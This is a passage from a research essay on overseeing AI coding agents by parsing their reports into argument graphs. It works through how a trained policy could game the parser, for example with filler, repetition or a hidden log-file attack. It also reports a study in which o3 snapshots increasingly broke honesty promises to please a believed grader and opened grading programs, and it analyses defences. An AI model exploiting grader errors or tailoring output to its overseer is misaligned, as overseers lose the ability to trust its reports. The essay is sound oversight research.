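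Researchers knew in 2024 that such scores were easy to inflate. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could exceed 80% precision on measures like FActScore without conveying substantial knowledge. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six measures of whether a summary is faithful to its source. Adding sentences with no content raised most of the scores, often by more than the gap between the scores of a less factual model and a more factual one.

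GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model, was the most robust of the six measures, though it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. The measures built on smaller specialised models were easier to inflate. Low-cost argument parsers classify relations with similar small models, so they may have similar weaknesses.

A more accurate grader seems to help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language-model judges that checked answers against a list of criteria. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of even stronger judges on 76–82% of judgments, and the stronger one on 92%. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at a score of 0.293 at step 200, while the policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. But the panel still rejected a fair share of the criteria that the stronger judge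 had newly credited. By analogy, a better parser should delay and reduce exploitation, but may not stop it.

### From a list of claims to a graph

In both factuality rewards and structured oversight, a program extracts claims from finished text and a fixed formula turns them into a score. But factuality rewards treat the claims as a list of unrelated items, so the features of a text that a model could gain from exploiting are different.

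| Feature of the text | Reward that counts supported claims | Verdict from an argument graph |
|---|---|---|
| A true but irrelevant claim | Can raise the reward | Changes nothing unless the parser invents a link |
| A repeated claim | Can raise the reward | Counts as another reason unless the parser merges the copies |
| A false claim | Lowers the reward if the search finds no evidence for it | Has an effect that depends on its base score |
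| An objection that the parser misses | Has no equivalent | Can turn a rejection into an acceptance |

With an accurate parser, a graph should handle filler better than a list does, because an irrelevant claim would have no edge to the claim under review. The protection is only as good as the parser's ability to recognise unrelated pairs. Suppose the patch report contains ten irrelevant sentences with a base score of 0.5, and each has a 10% chance of being read as support for the safety claim. One such mistake is enough to lift the claim from 0.4 to 0.5, which passes. The chance of at least one is

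1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Invented attacks would offset some of this, so the effect depends on whether the parser's false links are mostly support or mostly attack.

In other respects, a graph may be easier to exploit. VeriScore checks every claim against outside evidence, whereas DF-QuAD uses the base scores it is given without checking them. A relation also depends on two components and the connection between them, so a parser has more chances to make a mistake. But a policy has to trigger an error that affects the verdict, and many errors in a large graph don't. The factuality studies therefore make exploitation plausible, but they don't show how quickly it would appear or how much it would matter.

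### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

In the cases discussed so far, the policy had to find a parser error by chance before training could reinforce exploiting it. A model with beliefs about its grader might not need to find the error by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

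To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The models were snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

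The snapshots also increasingly sided with the grader across 14 coding tests about neutral matters of style, although the strength of the trend varied by test. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, some snapshots searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of the samples.

These results suggest that a policy which learns that a parser computes its reward could start tailoring its text to the parser before it has come across a parser error by chance. Such a policy would be hard to spot, because wherever the parser reads the text correctly, the policy would behave just like one optimized to argue well. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, though, and the grader in the documents was not an argument parser.

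### Whether an opponent would expose the exploit

A second model, rewarded for finding what is wrong with the first model's text, can point to the log file if the parser has overlooked it. But in structured oversight, this rebuttal reaches the verdict through the same parser. A second debater did help the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, but that judge read the arguments directly.

Suppose the opponent in the patch example argues that the exposed passwords make the patch unsafe, adding a component with a base score of 0.8. The table shows the strength of the safety claim under DF-QuAD after three different errors in reading the original report.

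| Error in reading the report | Before the rebuttal | Parser reads the rebuttal correctly | Parser repeats its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the log file's attack on the claim | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reads that attack as support | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Invents an attack from the tests on the log file | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

In the last column, the patch passes every time. Systematic errors are likely to repeat, and they are the ones that training can exploit. Rephrasing the point would help the opponent if each attempt had an independent chance of success, but not if the parser keeps failing for the same reason. A parser that merges repeated points might even merge the restated rebuttal into the component it had already misread.

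In the second row, the parser reads the rebuttal correctly, but the patch still passes because the log file still counts as a reason to deploy it. The opponent's best objection would be that the parser has misread the report. That objection targets an edge, and a graph with only support and attack edges between components cannot represent it. The opponent can instead attack the statement about the log file, which is true, or add more attacks on the safety claim.

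An opponent could challenge an edge directly if the debate took place inside the parser, as it does in Baba and Chudziak's system. But the verdict would then depend again on a judge who reads text, and a skilled debater might mislead that judge.

Training the opponent as well could help. It would learn which ways of stating an objection the parser recognises, and some of the policy's exploits would stop earning reward. But the opponent's reward also has an error term. The opponent could learn to make the parser report attacks that aren't in the text, and under grounded semantics a single unanswered attack would be enough to defeat a sound claim.

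## Ways to limit the damage from extraction errors

An opponent whose objections pass through the parser can't reliably correct the parser's mistakes, so a developer needs other defences. Some keep the parser but rely less on its output. Others get the argument's structure from another source or don't use a graph at all. Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences on graphs mined from AI agents' reports, so the evidence comes from related tasks and worked examples.

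### Weighting edges by confidence

In most mined graphs an edge either exists or doesn't, even if the parser's model barely preferred one label to the others. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* keeps that information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, usually stored as a logarithm. For each pair of arguments, the software reads these log-probabilities for the words "Attack", "Support" and "Unrelated" and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The strength of an attack edge is then

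strength = p(attack) − [p(support) + p(unrelated)] = 2 × p(attack) − 1

and support edges work the same way. In the paper's tests, an edge needs a strength above 0, or a probability above 50%. The semantics multiplies an attacker's strength by the strength of its edge, so a doubtful attack does less damage.

The researchers wrote ten short debates and ran the method with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They had no gold annotation, so they counted relations that were probably wrong. Debaters seldom attack their own arguments, but when the researchers simply prompted the model for relations, 17.75% of the attacks it found were on an argument by the same speaker. When they used log-probabilities, the share was 7.17%. The share of supports that were for another speaker's argument fell from 14.93% to 1.08%.

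Part of the first improvement comes from a larger total number of attacks, because the new method labelled 45.6% of all pairs as attacks and the old one 32.6%. Per 100 pairs, the suspicious attacks still fell from about 5.8 to 3.3. The check doesn't show whether the attacks between opponents were right, and it can't be used on a report with a single author.

The method adds little computation, but it needs access to the model's log-probabilities, which may be overconfident. The paper lists edge strengths for only one debate, and more than half of the edges in it had a strength above 0.9, which means a probability above 95%.

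Weakening doubtful edges can also backfire in a safety review. Suppose the parser assigns a 70% probability to the log file's attack on "this patch is safe to deploy". The edge then has a strength of 0.4, which reduces the attack from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Under DF-QuAD the claim scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.32) = 0.64, so the patch passes even though the attack is probably real. The attack would need a probability above 87.5% to stop the patch.

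### Adding up the possible graphs

The other way to use these probabilities is to keep each possible graph separate. A probabilistic argumentation framework attaches a probability to every argument and every attack. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (Popescu and Wallner, 2024) studies a version in which each choice of which uncertain parts to include gives one possible graph. To get that graph's probability, you multiply the probabilities of the parts it includes by one minus the probability of each part it leaves out. The probability that a claim is acceptable is the sum of the probabilities of all the graphs in which the claim is acceptable under the semantics.

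For example, suppose the log file (A) attacks the safety claim (C) with probability 0.7, and the build script that deletes the log file (D) attacks A with probability 0.6. Grounded semantics gives these results:

| A attacks C | D attacks A | Probability of the graph | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Accepted |
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Rejected |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Accepted |
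| No | No | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Accepted |

The claim stands with probability 0.42 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.72. An overseer who wants to be 95% sure before accepting a patch would not accept this one.

This calculation separates how serious an objection is from how likely it is to be an objection at all. In the DF-QuAD example with a single uncertain attack, there is a 70% chance that the correct strength is 0.4 and a 30% chance that it is 0.8. The probability that the claim should pass is therefore only 30%, although the weighted edge gave it a strength of 0.64 and even the average over the two graphs is 0.52.

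The number of graphs doubles with each uncertain edge, so 30 uncertain edges give more than a billion graphs. Popescu and Wallner prove that computing a claim's exact probability of acceptance is #P-complete even when the attacks form no loops. That makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known fast general method. Their algorithm instead computes the probability that a given set of arguments exactly matches one of the acceptable sets, and it handled up to 750 arguments, depending on how the attacks were arranged. An overseer can estimate a claim's probability of acceptance by having software draw 1,000 graphs at random according to their probabilities and run the semantics on each. The share of graphs in which the claim is accepted will usually be within about three percentage points of the exact answer.

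More seriously, the product formula assumes that errors are independent. If two unanswered attacks on a claim each have a probability of 0.7, the claim survives with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But if the parser is either right about both or wrong about both, that probability is 0.3. The sum also leaves out any component that the parser never extracted.

Missing premises need a different treatment, because some semantics give an argument no strength unless facts back every one of its premises. *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (Rago, Vasileiou et al., 2024) introduces a semantics that still gives such an argument some strength, as with an objection to carbon dioxide measurements that comes with no evidence. A parser that lost an objection's evidence would then do less harm, but an objection that never had any evidence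 would also get some strength.

### Reporting only stable verdicts

A developer who doesn't trust the parser's probabilities can use an incomplete argumentation framework, which instead marks each argument and attack as certain or uncertain. A completion is one way of settling all the uncertain parts, and a claim is stable if it has the same status in every completion. The overseer reports the status of stable claims and refers the rest to a person. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) describes a version that also allows attacks of unknown direction, which would suit a parser that can detect a conflict between two components but not which one attacks the other.

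The same test works with DF-QuAD. Suppose the patch report lists a second problem, "the patch breaks the password-reset page" (B), with a base score of 0.7. The two attacks have a combined strength of 0.94 and the support has a strength of 0.6, so the claim scores 0.33. There are 18 ways to change one pair's label without creating a loop.

| Change to one pair | Number of ways | Strength of C | Verdict at 0.5 |
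|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an edge | 3 | 0.03 to 0.45 | Rejected |
| Add an edge between S, A and B | 12 | 0.09 to 0.49 | Rejected |
| Turn S's support into an attack | 1 | 0.01 | Rejected |
| Turn an attack on C into support | 2 | 0.54 or 0.61 | Accepted |

Without the second problem, half of the possible changes reversed the verdict. Now only two of 18 do, and both involve reading an attack as support, a mistake that was rare in the online conversations that Bhargava and colleagues studied. An overseer willing to rule it out could report the rejection without asking anyone.

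Acceptances are harder to protect. If the parser misses the log file's attack and there is no second problem, the claim scores 0.8. Adding the missing edge lowers the score to 0.4, so the test would catch the error, but it would also flag any unlinked sentence with a base score above 0.6, even a harmless one. Testing every possible edge would send almost every long report to a person. The overseer therefore has to test only plausible edges, such as those with a probability of at least 10%, and will still miss an attack that the parser confidently ruled out.

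A reviewer may not need to read the whole report to resolve a referral. With the build script in the graph and only one problem, the claim scores 0.6 if D attacks A and 0.4 if it doesn't. The reviewer only has to decide whether deleting the log file before release answers the objection. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (Xiong and Zhang, 2025) defines an uncertain part as relevant if settling it decides the outcome in at least one situation, and strongly relevant if no stable answer is possible without settling it.

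For a report with 30 components, there are 1,740 ways to change one label, about 1.5 million to change two and about 875 million to change three. Xiong and Zhang note that in Dung's attack graphs, finding the relevant uncertainties for a single argument can take exponential time under all the common semantics. They found fast methods for a related question, whether a whole set of arguments is acceptable together, but not under grounded semantics.

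With gradual semantics, two calculations can sometimes show whether uncertain edges could change the verdict. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) proves that under DF-QuAD and several similar rules, strengthening an attack edge in a graph without loops never raises the strength of its target. If all the certain and uncertain edges together form a tree, each edge can push the main claim in only one direction. Setting every uncertain edge to the value that most weakens the claim gives the claim's lowest possible strength, and setting every uncertain edge to the value that most strengthens it gives the highest. The verdict is stable if both results are on the same side of the threshold. This method can fail when a component affects the claim by more than one route.

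Another option is a semantics that reacts less strongly to each attack. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) finds that under DF-QuAD, an attacker with a base score close to 1 drives its target's score almost to 0, whatever the target's own base score. That may be desirable when safety is at stake, but it makes the result less robust to noisy inputs. The gentler quadratic energy rule gives the patch 0.48 with the correct graph and 0.63 if the parser misses the attack, compared with 0.40 and 0.80 under DF-QuAD. At a threshold of 0.5, the error still reverses the verdict. If scores between 0.3 and 0.7 were treated as uncertain and sent to a person, the same error would make DF-QuAD wrongly accept the patch, while quadratic energy would send it for review. But quadratic energy would also send for review a sound patch with the same single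 reason in its favor and no attacks, because that patch scores 0.63 too.

### Several parsers and a random audit

If parsers make different mistakes, running several on each report should catch some of the errors. Suppose three parsers each find 70% of real attacks, and each has a 1% chance of inventing an attack on the main claim from any of 20 unrelated components.

| Rule for drawing an attack | Chance of finding a real attack | Chance of at least one false attack |
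|---|---|---|
| One parser | 70% | 18% |
| At least two of three agree | 78% | 0.6% |
| Any of three | 97% | 45% |

The majority rule almost eliminates false attacks but still misses more than a fifth of the real ones. Drawing an edge whenever any parser finds one misses fewer real attacks but adds more false ones, which suits a reviewer who would rather deal with many false alarms than miss a leaked password.

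These figures assume that the parsers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all three miss the same fifth of attacks, perhaps because those attacks contain no word such as "however", and that each parser finds 87.5% of the rest. Each still finds 70% overall, but accepting an edge from any parser now finds only about 80%. Adding more parsers of the same kind would never raise that figure above 80%. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors argument parsers share. They probably share a fair number, since the three strongest models in one study all tended to mistake neutral sentences about the death penalty for arguments against it. Parsers that work differently, such as one that labels pairs and one that reads the whole report at once, may share fewer errors.

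A random audit can find errors that every parser makes. People read a sample of reports, draw their own graphs without seeing the parser's, and compare the verdicts. If 100 audited acceptances contain no wrong verdict, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate of false acceptances is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 audited acceptances, again with no wrong verdict. Audits can easily miss rare exploits, since a trick that appears in one report in 200 has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 100.

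Bąba and Chudziak recommend putting human review last in the order of checks. This saves time, and they have reason to be wary of the model reviewer, which sometimes gave different verdicts on identical graphs. But when extraction misses an attack, it can leave a tidy graph that passes every check before human review. An overseer using this order would still need to audit some of the graphs that passed.

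### Having the model state its own structure

A developer can avoid having to extract an argument graph from the model's report by requiring the model to submit one with it. For the patch, the coding model would list its claim and reasons, mark the log file as an attack, and cite the sentence each node is based on. Anyone who disagrees can then contest a specific part of the graph.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* proves that contesting a tree-shaped graph under DF-QuAD can't have the opposite of the intended effect. Contesting it may still have no effect. If the claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter with a strength of 1, no number of attacks on the claim itself can bring it below 0.5. A model that chose its own base scores could use this to pass every time until somebody attacked the supporter, so somebody else should set the scores.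 The paper also proves a stricter guarantee for quadratic energy, under which contesting an argument normally changes the result.

The larger problem is that the text and the stated graph may disagree. The coding model could mention the log file in its report but leave it out of the graph, or include it with no edge to the safety claim. A person who reads only the graph wouldn't know about the discrepancy. Software can check that every sentence in the report either appears in the graph or is labeled as not part of the argument, but a reader or a parser has to decide whether the label is right. A parser is more useful as a check than as the source of the verdict, because a parsing error would then cause an unnecessary referral instead of a wrong verdict. However, comparing the parser's output with the stated graph can't reveal an omission that the parser and the model both make, or a problem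 that the model left out of both the report and the graph.

Contesting also takes people's time. When Dejl and colleagues corrected their shared treatment graphs after looking at one patient, overall results improved across the full set of patients. But a graph of one report on one patch applies only to that report, so correcting it doesn't help with later cases. During training, with perhaps a million reports, people will contest only a tiny share.

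### Letting a judge read the text

The most drastic remedy is to drop the graph. No published study appears to compare verdicts from mined graphs with a judge's verdicts on the same AI-written reports, but two studies compare direct answers with graphs that a language model wrote.

*Argumentative Large Language Models* also tested asking each model directly whether a claim was true, across 22 combinations of model and dataset. When the claim in the three-node graph started at a neutral 0.5, the direct answer was more accurate in 21 of them. When the claim started at the model's own estimate, the direct answer was more accurate in ten, the graph was more accurate in eight, and the two tied in four. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, was also slightly more accurate on the medical claims when asked directly.

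Graphs did slightly better in the brain tumour study. Besides the shared graphs, Dejl and colleagues tested a version that wrote a new graph for each patient and treatment. Its scores matched 82% to 87% of the labels, slightly fewer than the direct answers did. But it ranked the treatments by suitability better than the direct answers in all eight set-ups, scoring 0.96 to 0.98 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, against 0.95 to 0.96. It also processed four to five times as much text as the direct answers, while the shared graphs used less than a third as much.

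Neither study used a parser, so neither was exposed to parsing errors, and a verdict from a mined graph would probably compare less well. Sanayei and colleagues' results can't settle this, because their standard was itself a ranking computed by a formal semantics.

Judges who read arguments make plenty of mistakes too. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after discussing them with GPT-4o. After a debate between two copies of the model, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Only about half of the people who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Language models did better as judges when the researchers prompted them to imitate people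 with particular backgrounds and beliefs, reaching 78.5% after a debate.

The judge should also see as much of the original material as possible. In Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, judges who read the article did better than judges who saw only a debate about it.

The main argument for a direct judge is that it can use everything in the text. It doesn't have to reduce "the tests never run the logging code" to support, attack or neither, and it can connect a claim on page one with a known issue on page six without classifying hundreds of pairs. But it can still misread how statements relate, just as a parser can, and the only record of the mistake may be the judge's own explanation, which may not reflect how it decided. With a graph, a reviewer can find the wrong edge, correct it and run the rule again.

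For a decision about a single important patch, accuracy probably matters more than a tidy record, and the evidence slightly favours the direct judge. An overseer who can run both the judge and the graph could refer every disagreement to a person. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and the graph 15%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 22% of reports and both be wrong on only 1.5%. The 1.5% would be higher if the same misleading sentences tend to fool both.

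### Countermeasures during training

Verdicts used as rewards need extra protection, because training can make an error that survives all these checks more common. One option is to vary the parser. Suppose a particular phrasing makes one of three parsers miss the log file's attack, so that this parser gives the patch 0.8 and the other two give it 0.4. If training picks a parser at random each time, the phrasing earns 0.53 on average. This is less than the 0.8 the model would earn by removing the log file, but more than the 0.4 it would earn if every parser caught the attack, so training would still push weakly towards the exploit. Using the lowest of the three scores removes that incentive, but it also lowers the scores of sound reports that any one parser misreads. If each parser wrongly rejects 10% of sound reports independently, taking the lowest score rejects about 27%. Neither approach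 helps when all three parsers make the same error.

The developer can also retrain the parser while the policy is learning. People would periodically draw graphs for a sample of recent reports and add them to the parser's training data. Most of the sample should be high-scoring reports, because exploits are concentrated there, but it should also include ordinary ones, or the parser may learn to find attacks where there are none. Nobody appears to have tested this with an argument parser. Each round needs new human annotation, and the policy can start exploiting a different error before the next round. Generated examples would require less human work, but when Cakar and Kristensson trained relation classifiers on them, the classifiers learned the generator's quirks.

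Studies of rewards for factual accuracy show why a developer might also penalise filler and repetition. Jiang and colleagues built a filter for scores that count supported claims. It discards claims that don't follow from the text, and if one claim follows from another, it keeps only one. It also gives more weight to claims that are hard to guess from trivial statements such as "this person exists". The filter made scores much harder to inflate.

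The rule against repetition also works well for graphs. If the patch report includes "all tests pass" and later "no test fails", DF-QuAD counts them as two reasons and the claim's strength rises from 0.40 to 0.52, which is enough to pass. Merging the two brings it back to 0.40. The filter uses a language model to check whether one reason implies another, so it will sometimes merge reasons that are separate.

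A penalty for filler is riskier. In a graph, the natural definition of filler is a sentence with no path to the claim under review. If the parser misses the log file's attack, the sentence about the passwords counts as filler, and the penalty would teach the model to leave it out. A developer who penalises filler therefore needs a separate reward for reporting problems, based on a check that doesn't use the parser.
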